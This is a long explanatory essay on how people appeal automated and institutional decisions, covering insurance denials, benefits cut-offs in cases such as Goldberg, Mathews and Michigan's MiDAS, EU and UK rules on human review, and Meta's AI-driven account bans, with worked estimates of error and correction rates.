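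This minimum holds no matter who appeals, but when few people do, it can be far too low to be useful. In the two invented examples it comes to 0.3% and 0.12%, when the real error rates are 5% and 20%. A high count of reversals can therefore show that a system is bad, but a system with few reversals may still be bad. To learn about the decisions nobody appealed, someone has to check a random sample of them.

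For Medicare Advantage, the minimum error rate depends on what counts as an error. Insurers reversed 9.3% of all their denials at least in part, but KFF notes that some of the original requests may have lacked the necessary documents. Agarwal and colleagues would not count such cases as errors, because the second reviewer saw evidence that the first did not. But a patient who was entitled to the treatment was still wrongly denied it. Excluding these cases makes sense when judging the insurer's reviewers, but including them gives a better estimate of how many people need redress.

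A similar check works for the EU platforms, which report their own *precision*, the share of their automated actions that were correct. Facebook reports 96% and YouTube 86% for user content. If each platform's figure holds for all the actions it took on its own initiative, the eight platforms made about 29 million mistakes in the second half of 2025, an error rate of 3.7%. The nearly 50 million reversals in two years average about 12.5 million per half-year, or 1.6% of actions. That is lower than the estimated error rate, so the reversals do not contradict the reported precision.

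But the two figures together would also mean that platforms correct about two in five of their mistakes, which seems implausibly high. The DSA does not define accuracy, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, so a platform could count as mistakes only the removals it reversed on appeal. Every removal that nobody contested would then count as correct, and the platform would appear to correct nearly all its errors.

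### What stops people

Many people do not know they can appeal. In a 2023 KFF survey of insured American adults, 40% believed they had a legal right to appeal a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert, 51% were unsure, and 9% thought they had no such right. This may be one reason patients in the ACA plans sought external review of only about 4% of the denials that insurers had upheld. Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) links users' awareness of their right to dispute a decision to the willingness of platforms to tell them about it, since platforms are in the best position to do so. The centre settles disputes between users and platforms. About two-thirds of the nearly 10,000 disputes it received in its first months fell outside its remit, so even people who know they can complain may not know where to do it.

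Users have little reason to appeal if the form doesn't let them submit the evidence that proves their case. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA* reports the European Commission's preliminary finding that Meta's appeal process makes it hard for EU users to explain why they disagree or to support their case with evidence. Meta denies breaking the law and says it has changed its appeal tools.

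Deadlines matter most to people who are ill or in the middle of moving house. The DSA gives users six months to appeal, which is generous compared with the 60 days a refused US borrower has to request a free credit report. Fear is harder to measure. Someone on benefits may worry that an appeal will lead the agency to review the rest of her claim, and a seller may not want to annoy the marketplace that brings in all his customers.

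Institutions sometimes put up these obstacles on purpose. In *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026) used news reports, official statements and court documents to examine 43 disputes over AI systems. They list restricting people's ability to contest as one of six ways institutions respond. They picked well-documented, high-impact cases, so the study doesn't show how often this happens.

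Far less is known about who gives up. The KFF survey offers a clue about income because it compares people by type of insurance. Only 34% of people in marketplace plans knew of their right to external review, compared with 45% in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 58% in Medicare. Income is evidently not the only factor, since people in Medicaid were more likely to know of the right than people who buy their own plans. But the groups also differ in age and health, and the survey asked what people believed, not what they would do. People who know about a right may also not use it, and only a tenth of those who had recently had trouble with their insurer had formally appealed.

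Medicare Advantage insurers report appeals only as totals for each contract, so the data cannot show whether sicker or poorer patients appeal less. In 2026 the government began a pilot to collect more detailed data by plan and service, which it expects to extend to all plans in 2027.

It is also unclear how appeals vary by language. The EU requires large platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation in each of its 24 official languages, but Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram did so for all 24. X covered seven, and TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead. On most platforms, a regulator could not tell whether Maltese speakers suffer more wrong removals than German speakers, or whether they appeal as often.

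### When a chatbot writes the appeal

A chatbot can read a denial letter, find the relevant clause in the policy, list the documents to send and draft the appeal. This removes much of the work, and it helps most with obstacles that people used to pay for help with, such as legal language or poor English. It doesn't help someone who never learned of the decision, and it can't supply a missing medical record. KFF expects AI tools to help patients and doctors appeal, and also to reduce the administrative errors that cause some wrong denials. If those errors fall enough, there could be fewer appeals.

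The Medicare Advantage figures show no surge in appeals up to 2024, when chatbots were already in wide use. People appealed 11.7% of refusals in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024. The growing workload of Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears unfair dismissal claims, suggests that chatbots do lead to more claims, but its workload also grows when employers dismiss more people. A chatbot also saves applicants more work on a dismissal claim, because writing one takes more effort than asking an insurer to reconsider.

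### Does effort filter out weak claims?

One argument for leaving appeals a little difficult is that the effort discourages people who expect to lose. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a $200 bill for each of two patients. One is fairly sure her plan covers it and gives herself a 60% chance of winning, so an appeal is worth $120 to her. The other suspects the insurer is right and gives himself a 5% chance, so an appeal is worth $10 to him. If the paperwork takes an evening that each values at $50, she appeals and he doesn't, and the reviewers don't have to read his claim. If a chatbot cuts the cost to $5, both appeal.

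The filter works only if the evening's effort is about equally burdensome for everyone. Someone who is just out of hospital or struggles with English may find the same form as burdensome as losing $150, and so abandon a claim she would probably have won. People also have to judge their chances correctly, which is hard for the 51% who were unsure whether they had a right to external review. Small claims drop out whether or not they are good, because a 60% chance of recovering a $60 bill is worth only $36. In these cases, the effort deters people who are less able to appeal, while confident people still file weak claims.

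The best evidence comes from Medicare Advantage. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of refusals that people appealed rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, but KFF found that insurers still reversed more than 80% of the appeals in each year. If the effort of appealing had mainly deterred weak claims, the extra appeals should have failed more often. If only 40% of them had succeeded, the overall reversal rate would have fallen to about two-thirds. Insurers may also have begun refusing more requests that deserved approval, which would have kept the rate up. Even so, when four in five appeals succeed, there are few weak claims to filter out.

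In traditional Medicare in 2022, lower appeal rates did not consistently go with higher success rates. People appealed only 1.5% of refusals for certain medical equipment and won 63.9% of those appeals, while for ambulance transport they appealed 19.6% and won 26.3%. Those figures are consistent with the effort of appealing screening out weak claims, but for certain hospital outpatient services people appealed only 6.6% of refusals and won just 22.2% of the appeals. The rules for ambulances and wheelchairs are also quite different, which makes the rates hard to compare. And the claims behind the 98.5% of equipment refusals that nobody appealed may have been as good as those that were appealed.

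### Cheap appeals with the same staff

The effect of making appeals easier depends on who then appeals and on whether the deployer hires more reviewers. The table uses the invented deployer from earlier, which makes a million adverse decisions, 50,000 of them wrong, and has enough staff to review 24,000 appeals at ten minutes each. When it receives more than that, it picks 24,000 at random and refuses the rest without reading them.

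| | Before | Everyone appeals twice as often | Correctly decided people respond more | Wronged people respond more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals by wronged people | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Appeals by correctly decided people | 19,000 | 38,000 | 95,000 | 38,000 |
| All appeals | 24,000 | 48,000 | 105,000 | 68,000 |
| Correction rate with the same staff | 5.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% | 11.4% |
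| Correction rate if staff review every appeal | 5.4% | 10.8% | 10.8% | 32.4% |

With the same staff, the number of mistakes the deployer corrects depends only on the mix of strong and weak claims among the appeals. If everyone appeals twice as often, that number stays the same, and which wronged people get help becomes a matter of luck. If people with weak claims increase their appeals more than others do, the deployer corrects fewer mistakes, even though twice as many wronged people appeal. In the last column, the deployer corrects twice as many mistakes without adding reviewers.

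Longer appeals also take more time to review. If chatbots turn a short complaint into five pages and each review takes 15 minutes, the same staff can review only 16,000 appeals, and every figure in the fourth row falls by a third.

In the extreme case, everyone has a personal AI agent that contests every refusal as soon as it arrives. All million people appeal, so reviewers can no longer infer from an appeal that the person believes they were wronged. Only one appeal in 20 comes from somebody who was. Reviewing 24,000 at random would correct 648 mistakes, or 1.3% of the total.

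A longer form would not help much, since the agents would fill it in. The deployer could instead let people appeal with one click and then ask for the fact that would change the outcome. The woman with somebody else's missed payments on her file would need only a minute to name the account that isn't hers. A person whose file is accurate could not honestly name such a fact, but a chatbot could invent one for him, so the deployer would have to check each answer against a record the applicant does not control.

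## Hearings and protection while waiting: benefits decisions

Someone who appeals has to convince a reviewer that the decision was wrong and get by until the reviewer rules. Benefits law deals with both problems. A *hearing* lets people put their case directly to the person who will decide it and answer the evidence against them. *Interim protection* keeps a decision from taking effect during the appeal, which for benefits usually means that payments continue.

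### Goldberg v. Kelly

In the late 1960s, New York City stopped Juan DeJesus's welfare payments because he had refused counselling for drug addiction. DeJesus said he did not use drugs. The city resumed his payments the day after he filed his complaint, though nobody had determined whether he used drugs. He was one of 20 people whose lawsuits led to *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), in which the U.S. Supreme Court held that welfare recipients have a constitutional right to a hearing before their payments stop.

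By the time of the ruling, the city let people object before it stopped their payments. It sent a letter with its reasons, and the recipient had seven days to ask a senior official to review the file and to add a written statement. If the official agreed with the cut-off, the payments stopped at once. A full hearing came only afterwards, and in practice it took longer than the 10 working days that state rules called for.

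The Supreme Court held that the government may not stop benefits before a hearing when recipients have nothing else to live on. A family that loses its only income must immediately find money for food and rent, which leaves it less able to fight the decision. Stopping payments before a hearing therefore also reduces the share of wronged people who appeal.

The hearing can be informal, but the recipient must be able to speak to the decision-maker, question the witnesses against them and bring a lawyer if they have one. The decision-maker must not have taken part in the original decision, must rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and must give reasons. The Court thought written statements unrealistic for people with little schooling and no professional help. Speaking in person also lets recipients find out which point worries the official and respond to it. A state that keeps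 paying until the full hearing doesn't have to hold a preliminary one as well, which can save the agency some work.

The right to question witnesses is harder to apply when the evidence is a database record. The nearest equivalent is probably to show people the record that counted against them, and to have someone present who knows how the agency compiled it and what it leaves out. HMRC gave Jess Paine neither when she asked why it had a record of a flight she never took.

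### Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years later the Court refused to extend this right to disability benefits. Eldridge, who had been unable to work because of anxiety and back trouble, reported in March 1972 that he was no better. A state agency obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, told him it thought he had recovered, and invited him to reply. He disputed its account in writing, but his payments ended after July.

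Powell's majority opinion in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) set out a test that US courts still use. Courts weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and how much additional safeguards would reduce that risk, and the government's interest, including the cost of extra procedure.

Eldridge's case looked weaker than DeJesus's on each of these points. Disability insurance does not depend on financial need, so a recipient might have other income. The decision depends mostly on medical reports, which an official can read without meeting anyone. Powell also expected that if payments continued until the hearing, most people would ask for one.

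The first point was open to doubt even then. According to government figures from 1965, the median savings of a disabled worker's family were $940, and people waited over a year between losing their benefits and getting a decision after a hearing. Losing disability insurance could also disqualify a person from the federal welfare programme for disabled people, because both used the same definition of disability. Powell replied that food stamps and local welfare were available.

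The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Claimants' supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among those who appealed to a judge. The government counted reversals as a share of all denials, which gave 12.2%, or 3.3% without the reversals made at the earlier, quicker stage. Powell gave all three figures limited weight because claimants could submit new evidence at any point, and 30% to 40% of appealed cases involved a new medical examination. The government's method also assumes that everyone who gave up was correctly denied.

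Congress later softened the result by letting people whom the agency finds medically recovered choose to keep their payments until a judge rules. They may have to repay the money if they lose.

### The test applied to an automated cut-off

The Court did no arithmetic, and Powell wrote that financial cost alone should not control the outcome. But a rough calculation shows how much depends on the software's error rate.

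Suppose an agency's software compares two databases and selects 10,000 households, each receiving $1,000 a month, to lose their benefits. The agency can stop the payments at once and hold hearings nine months later, or it can first send each household the record it relied on and wait a month for an answer. Assume that the replies catch 60% of the mistakes, that letters and replies cost $30 a household, and that each wrongful cut-off causes $6,000 of damage through late fees, loans and lost housing, beyond the lost benefits that are eventually repaid.

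| | 60% of cut-offs wrong | 5% of cut-offs wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly selected | 6,000 | 500 |
| Mistakes caught in the extra month | 3,600 | 300 |
| Damage avoided | $21.6 million | $1.8 million |
| Cost of letters and replies | $0.3 million | $0.3 million |
| Extra month paid to ineligible households | $4.0 million | $9.5 million |
| Net result | +$17.3 million | −$8.0 million |

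A month's notice covers its cost once about 22% of the cut-offs are wrong. HMRC eventually cleared 59% of the parents whose child benefit it had suspended, so notice would clearly be worth the cost in a programme like that. At a 5% error rate, giving everyone a month's notice would not cover its cost, but cheaper safeguards are available. If staff checked the agency's other records before stopping any payments, at the same $30 a household, they would only have to catch 50 of the 500 mistakes to cover the cost.

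An agency that has never checked a sample of its software's decisions cannot know how accurate they are. In Mathews v. Eldridge, Justice Powell told courts to give substantial weight to officials' good-faith judgment that their procedures are fair. That deference is reasonable when officials know how their procedures perform, but much less so when they have bought a system and never tested it.

### Appealing a disability refusal in the United States

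When someone claims disability benefits from the Social Security Administration (SSA), a state agency makes the first decision. If it refuses the claim, the claimant can ask for *reconsideration*, in which the state agency looks at the case again, usually with different staff. The next step is a hearing before an administrative law judge, who works for the SSA but considers the case afresh and can take new evidence. After that, the SSA's Appeals Council can choose to review the case, and a federal court can check whether substantial evidence supports the decision.

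The waiting times below for fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, come from the Social Security Administration's *Annual Performance Report FYs 2025–2027*. The 2026 times are based on the reductions reported in *Social Security Administration Claims Best Performance in Agency History for FY 2026* (2026), except the one for reconsideration, which is the agency's forecast. The success rates come from the Empire Justice Center, a legal advocacy group.

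| Stage | Claimants who win on appeal | Average time, 2025 | Average time, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial claim | (not an appeal) | 226 days | about 191 days |
| Reconsideration | 16% | 241 days | 230 days (forecast) |
| Hearing before a judge | 50% | 284 days | about 270 days |

A claimant who needs all three stages waits about 23 months, plus the time to file each appeal. The wait has shortened considerably since 2023, when hearings alone averaged 450 days. More than 90% of hearings are now remote, according to the Social Security Administration's *Celebrating 70 Years of Disability* (2026).

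In 2025 the agency completed about 605,000 reconsiderations and received 414,000 requests for a hearing. If 84% of the reconsiderations failed, about four in five of the people denied then requested a hearing. Out of every 1,000 people who ask for reconsideration, about 160 win at that stage, 680 continue, and 340 of those win at the hearing. These are totals for one year and do not follow the same people, but they suggest that two-thirds of the eventual winners have to wait for a judge.

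A bill introduced in Congress in April 2026 would make reconsideration optional. Supporters say the step adds eight months on average, according to the Empire Justice Center. But reconsideration also keeps some cases from reaching judges. If everyone who now requests it went straight to a hearing, judges would receive 648,000 cases a year, 57% more than in 2025. The Social Security Administration had 15% fewer permanent staff in April 2026 than in fiscal year 2024. AARP's *Judge Losses Could Strain Disability System* (2026) reports that advocates fear the departure of judges could undo the recent progress.

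### Disability appeals in the United Kingdom

Personal Independence Payment (PIP) helps people in Britain with the extra costs of a disability. As with child benefit, claimants must request a mandatory reconsideration before they can appeal to the tribunal. For PIP, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) carries out the reconsideration.

Claimants won 67% of Personal Independence Payment hearings in the first quarter of 2026, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds*. They wait an average of 79 days for reconsideration and then 35 weeks for the tribunal, nearly 11 months in total. Social security appeals took 18 weeks in early 2013, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* The queue for benefits hearings grew by 39% in a year, to 113,000 cases.

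According to DWP's *Personal Independence Payment official statistics to April 2026*, tribunals overturned 3% of initial decisions. This is far below 67% because most people never reach a tribunal. The government's lawyers relied on the same contrast in *Mathews*.

How often DWP concedes appeals before the tribunal hears them is a better indication of how well the internal stage works, because DWP has already reconsidered each decision once by then. It conceded 19% of appeals against initial decisions and 45% of appeals against reviews of existing awards. Some claimants will have sent new evidence after the reconsideration, but a concession rate of 45% suggests that many of the cases could have ended months earlier.

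### What the gap between stages shows

Judges approve US disability claimants three times as often as state agencies do at reconsideration. The Social Security Administration rates 97.8% of the agencies' initial decisions as accurate, which would mean about 52,000 wrong decisions in 2025, but judges approved nearly 200,000 claims that year. The gap probably exists because the accuracy check covers whether a decision followed from the file as it stood, while the judge sees a different file.

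The hearing usually takes place more than a year after the first refusal, and some claimants have become sicker by then. Allsup (2026), a company that represents claimants, reports that 82% have a representative by then. A representative knows which medical records are missing and asks the doctor for them. The judge can ask how long the claimant can stand, which may not have been clear from a form.

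The claimants who reach a judge also differ from those at reconsideration. If reconsideration worked well, it would approve the strongest claims and leave judges with weaker ones, so success rates should fall from one stage to the next. People with poor claims may drop out, but only about one in five does, which is too few to explain a rise in the success rate from 16% to 50%.

An agency could find out how much of the gap comes from bad decisions by giving judges a random sample of files containing only the evidence available at the reconsideration. Suppose judges approve 50 claimants out of 100 at ordinary hearings, but only 20 when they see these files. Then 20 of the refusals were wrong on evidence the agency already had, and it needs better decision-makers or clearer rules. The other 30 depended on information that arrived later. For those cases, telephoning claimants before refusing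 them and asking what is missing would help more.

When a reviewer reverses an AI agent's decision, the deployer could very cheaply test what went wrong by adding the new evidence to the file and having the agent decide again. If the agent now approves the claim, the problem was missing evidence. If it still refuses, it is weighing the evidence wrongly, and the same fault has probably harmed other people.

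### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency went much further than New York had. From October 2013 to August 2015, it used a system called MiDAS to detect fraud and, in many cases, to rule on it without staff involvement. The software compared claimants' reports with those of their employers. If the two disagreed, the agency sent the claimant a questionnaire and recorded a finding of fraud if it got no reply within 10 days. It then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount.

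Many of the discrepancies were not real. MiDAS could take the total wages an employer reported for a three-month period and spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in February could then appear to have been earning while unemployed. Australia's Robodebt scheme relied on a similar averaging method. The questionnaires often went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended, sometimes years earlier. Some people learned of the accusation only when the state seized their tax refund or part of their wages.

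When the agency later reviewed these findings, it concluded that 85% of the 40,195 made by software alone were wrong. The error rate was about half that for the 22,589 findings in which staff had played some part, but at 44% it was still high. Altogether, the state had falsely accused about 44,000 people.

The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that victims could sue the state for damages for violating their right to due process. The state agreed that year to pay $20 million to settle the case, seven years after it stopped the automated rulings.

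The most damaging part of MiDAS's design was that it treated silence as an admission, even though many of the people accused had never seen the notice. When a credit bureau handles a dispute, by contrast, missing evidence counts in the consumer's favour. An agency that uses a rule like MiDAS's should at least confirm that the person received the notice.

### K.W. v. Armstrong in Idaho

Idaho's Medicaid programme gives adults with developmental disabilities an annual budget for care in their homes and communities. In 2011 many found that a new budget tool had cut theirs sharply. They could not find out how the state had reached these decisions, because it at first refused to disclose the formula, saying it was a trade secret.

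Some participants sued in 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*. A federal court barred the state from cutting budgets until it gave people adequate notice, which protected the whole group while the case continued. The state had to disclose how the tool worked, which revealed that the tool's designers had discarded most of their original historical records because the data were so poor. In 2016 the court held that the tool produced arbitrary results and that participants had no fair way to challenge them.

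An individual hearing would have done little to expose this, because a man whose budget had fallen could describe the help he needed to wash and eat but could not have known about the discarded records. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* presents recommendations from a workshop of officials, technologists and lawyers, where a woman with severe disabilities described how hard it was to challenge Idaho's automated assessment. The workshop's organisers recommend barring contractors from using trade secrecy to block a challenge. They also want people to be able to raise any legally relevant fact, even if the software does not use it. If the legal standard is medical necessity, for example, a reviewer must be free to find that care is necessary whatever the formula produced.

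### Should payments continue during the appeal?

If an agency stops paying and the claimant wins, she gets back pay but has gone months without income. If it keeps paying and she loses, it has paid out money it did not owe and may never recover. Let *q* be the chance that she wins, *H* the harm to her if she was entitled and the money stopped, *m* the number of months until the hearing, *B* the monthly benefit, and *r* the share of an overpayment the agency can recover. Continuing to pay costs less on average when

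qH > (1 − q)(1 − r)mB

For the invented agency described earlier, *H* is $6,000, *B* is $1,000 and *m* is nine. If the agency recovers 20% of overpayments, continuing to pay a claimant who loses costs it $7,200. Continuing the benefit is therefore cheaper when the claimant has at least a 55% chance of winning. British PIP claimants win more often than that and American disability claimants slightly less often, but many of these appeals concern starting or increasing a benefit, where there is no earlier payment to continue.

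This calculation treats a dollar lost by the agency as equal to a dollar lost by the household. But the agency spreads its losses over thousands of cases, whereas a family can lose its home over one. If the household's losses count double, the threshold falls to 38%. This difference in harm is the strongest argument for interim protection, and it resembles the reasoning in *Goldberg*, where the majority accepted that the state would probably never recover the overpayments.

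Justice Hugo Black, who dissented in *Goldberg*, objected that the government would have to keep paying people it believed were committing fraud. He also predicted that agencies would respond by investigating applicants exhaustively before granting benefits, so people in urgent need would wait longer for benefits to begin. Powell added in *Mathews* that money spent on the undeserving may eventually leave less for the deserving.

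Appeals made only to delay a cut in benefits are a more serious problem for the calculation. Suppose 1,000 people appeal and 600 of them are entitled to their benefits. Continuing everyone's payments prevents $3.6 million of harm and costs $2.9 million. If the promise of nine more months of income attracts another 200 people who know they will lose, the cost rises to $4.3 million and the policy does more harm than good. The extra 200 appeals also lengthen the queue for everyone else.

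The usual deterrent is to make claimants who lose repay the benefits they received while waiting. This discourages hopeless appeals, but it also discourages good ones, because a claimant with a 60% chance of winning faces a 40% chance of owing $9,000. As a compromise, the disability rules at the time of *Mathews* let the agency forgive the debt of someone who was not at fault if collecting it would be unfair or defeat the purpose of the benefit.

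Faster hearings work better because they reduce losses on both sides. If the hearing comes after three months and the harm shrinks in proportion, a wrongly stopped claimant loses $2,000 and a wrongly continued payment costs the agency $2,400. People who appeal only for delay also gain just three months of income, so fewer will do it. If 50 of them appeal instead of 200, continuing payments prevents $1.2 million of harm at a cost of $1.08 million, which makes the policy worthwhile again.

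## The right to human review: account bans

A disability claimant who keeps appealing eventually reaches a judge who considers the case afresh, but someone who loses an online account often cannot tell whether anyone has looked at their appeal. Many banned users therefore want *human review*, which means re-examination by a person with the authority, time and information to change the outcome. European law contains several versions of this right, which differ in how much the reviewer has to do.

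### Deciding, checking and signing

A company could describe very different procedures as human review. Suppose software bans a shopkeeper's account for fraud and she appeals. One reviewer reads her posts and her explanation and decides before looking at the software's verdict. Another starts from the verdict and looks for reasons to doubt it. A third clicks "confirm" and opens the next file.

The shopkeeper cannot tell from the refusal which reviewer she had, and the company may not know either. Counting how often reviewers overrule the software can mislead it. Imagine 1,000 appealed bans, of which 20 are wrong. A careful reviewer restores 15 of the 20 wrongly banned accounts, while a careless one restores 15 of the 1,000 at random to avoid looking idle. Both have overruled the software in 1.5% of cases, but the careless reviewer will usually have corrected no mistakes.

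A better test is to slip 50 bans the company knows are wrong into each reviewer's queue. The careful reviewer should overturn about 38 of them, and the careless reviewer about one. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing the account that brings in most of a person's income would probably qualify. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists the exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. A company that relies on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human intervention,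 give their point of view and contest the decision. According to EU regulators' guidelines, summarised in PANELFIT's *Right to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller*, the reviewer must be able to change the decision and must assess all the relevant data, including anything the person adds.

Article 22 of the GDPR is weak because it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a person takes a real part in the original decision, the article does not apply, and neither does its right to human intervention. A company therefore has a reason to add a person to the process and argue that the decision was not fully automated. If a court accepts this argument when the reviewer only signed off on the ban, the user is worse off than with no reviewer, because they lose the right to human intervention.

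The *SCHUFA* judgment rejected one version of this argument. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, scored a loan applicant, and a bank then refused the loan. The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A low score had led to refusal in almost all cases, and Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* concludes that involving bank staff would not have changed the result. But staff who checked every score carefully and found it sound would also have followed it nearly every time. A bank in that position would need other evidence that its staff used their own judgment.

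In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In April 2026 a compromise text kept the prohibition but loosened the contract exception, so that a company could rely on it even if a person could have made the decision, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). More automated decisions would then be lawful, and people would depend more on human intervention afterwards. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Parliament had not yet settled its own, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, so the amendments were not yet law.

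The Digital Services Act is more directly useful to banned users. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide complaints under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. This applies however the platform made the original decision, so a platform can't avoid the requirement by adding a token reviewer at the first stage. It is unclear, however, what counts as "supervision". A manager who oversees software that answers thousands of complaints a day is arguably supervising it, but each answer would still seem to be solely automated.

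Britain replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new rules took effect in February 2026. Companies may now leave most significant decisions to software if they tell people about them and offer human intervention afterwards. The rules remain stricter for sensitive data, such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* sets out. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, has told organisations that a reviewer's involvement must be active and more than token.

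The EU's Platform Work Directive goes furthest, but it covers only people who work through apps, such as drivers and delivery riders. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive also protects reviewers from dismissal or other punishment for overruling the software. This is sensible because a reviewer whose manager rewards speed or agreement with the software has good reason to uphold its decisions.

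| | Must a person make the original decision? | What the person affected can get afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, if the effects are significant and no exception applies | Human intervention, if the company relied on consent or a contract |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | No | A decision that qualified staff supervise |
| UK rules since February 2026 | No, except for some decisions that use sensitive data | Human intervention |
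| Platform Work Directive | Yes, to suspend or close a worker's account | A review with a written reply within two weeks |

### The Uber and Ola drivers

Uber closed the accounts of several drivers after its software found signs of fraud. The drivers sued in Amsterdam, arguing that an algorithm had in effect dismissed them. Uber replied that a specialist team in Kraków had investigated, and that two of its members had to agree before the company closed an account. A district court accepted this in 2021, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber had not shown that its staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers or told the court what qualifications the reviewers had.

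The parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, was easier, because its software had made deductions from a driver's earnings with no human involvement.

Uber lost because it could not prove that its reviewers had studied every file and agreed with the software for good reasons, though they may have done so. A company that logged what its reviewers opened, how long they took and how often they disagreed with the software would have a much stronger case. It is fair to put the burden of proof on the company, since the drivers had no way to find out what the reviewers in Kraków did.

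The drivers won the right to an explanation of the decisions, but not the right to get their accounts back. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam found that Uber had still not fully complied and imposed €584,000 in penalties.

### Meta gives AI more of the work

In March 2026 Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would use advanced AI for more of its content enforcement and rely less on outside contractors. In early tests, the new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes. They also worked in languages spoken by 98% of people online. Meta promised to introduce each system only after it had consistently outperformed existing methods, and said that people would keep "a key role" in the most critical decisions, including appeals against disabled accounts. It did not say how many of these appeals a person would read.

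That same month, Meta notified Camille Hanson that it had marked her accounts for deletion. She and her husband used them to run an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta accused her of fraud and deception but never told her which post was the problem, according to Notebookcheck. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. Constantin, drawing on *New York Times* reporting, adds that Meta later laid off thousands of staff, including people who had reviewed accounts and appeals.

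More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals. The signatures show how widespread the anger is, but not how many bans were wrong. According to *AI误删账号、人工客服缺位* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, the group that organised the petition also offers account recovery services, so it has a stake in the issue.

Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, told the *Times* that the company's new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than its staff and catch 10% more violations. He also said that Meta's older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper asked about. Those cases are therefore not evidence of how accurate the new tools are, but the use of older tools does not explain why the appeals failed.

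The 13% is also not evidence that AI should review its own bans. Suppose a tool bans 1,000 accounts, 50 of them wrongly. If Meta runs the same tool again on the same evidence, the tool will probably confirm all 50 wrong bans. Now suppose that staff review the bans instead, repeat half of the tool's mistakes, and restore the other 25 accounts. If they also restore 3% of the 950 accounts that deserved the ban, about 29, there are now 54 wrong outcomes instead of 50. The staff review may still be worthwhile, because Meta can catch a fraudster again, but a wrongly banned user with no further appeal has lost the account for good.

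Athenia Rodney's case shows why repeating the same check can fail. Rodney has run the group JuneteenthNY for 17 years, and Meta deleted her accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken them over. If the hackers posted the material, the software may have classified it correctly but attributed it to the wrong person, and a second scan would have confirmed the ban. A person who checked the login records might have noticed the hack. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the *Times* intervened.

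In May 2026, hackers also used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot to target 34,000 Instagram accounts, Constantin reports. Reviewers must therefore check who is asking for the account, and check more carefully when the support system has more power. Jasmine Ault, the marketing consultant in Toronto, had the opposite problem because she could reach only chatbots, according to *Canadian says Meta won't let her talk to a human* (Karadeglija, 2026).

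Human review does not always help the user. According to Slashdot's summary of BBC reporting, one user spent a month appealing a ban in 2025, and the BBC understood that a moderator had double-checked the ban and found a breach of the rules. Outsiders cannot tell whether the moderator reassessed the case or simply approved the earlier decision.

### The Oversight Board's first account case

Meta's Oversight Board normally rules on individual posts, but on 4 June 2026 it published its first decision about a whole account, in a case Meta had referred. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and its owner had twice posted a journalist's face with a bullseye over it. In *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), the Board's members agreed that Meta was right to ban him permanently.

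They were less happy with Meta's process. Meta had not reviewed either threat promptly, and acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. After her first complaint, it removed a different post, in which the man had insulted her. Staff found the threats only after her second. The man had little chance to learn from earlier penalties, because Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts. It had restricted his account ten times, but only by stopping him from broadcasting live. Meta's published rules also contradicted each other. The threshold for a 30-day restriction was five violations on one page and ten on another.

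The Oversight Board received more than 750 eligible public comments, mostly from users who did not understand why they had been banned or thought the ban was wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. One commenter wrote in the Board's *Public Comments Portal* that the appeal "feels like a second automated step rather than meaningful review". People who choose to comment are not a representative sample, so the comments cannot be used to estimate how often these problems occur.

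The decision sets out principles for the whole industry but makes no formal recommendations to Meta, because the case was a pilot. The Board said that users should be able to give written reasons for an appeal and still see the reasons for a ban after losing the account, and that platforms should disclose the part automation played. It wrote that an appeal is not effective if the company runs the same decision through the same automated process. It wanted human review to go first to borderline cases, especially where a single violation leads to a permanent ban, but did not ask for a person to review every ban.

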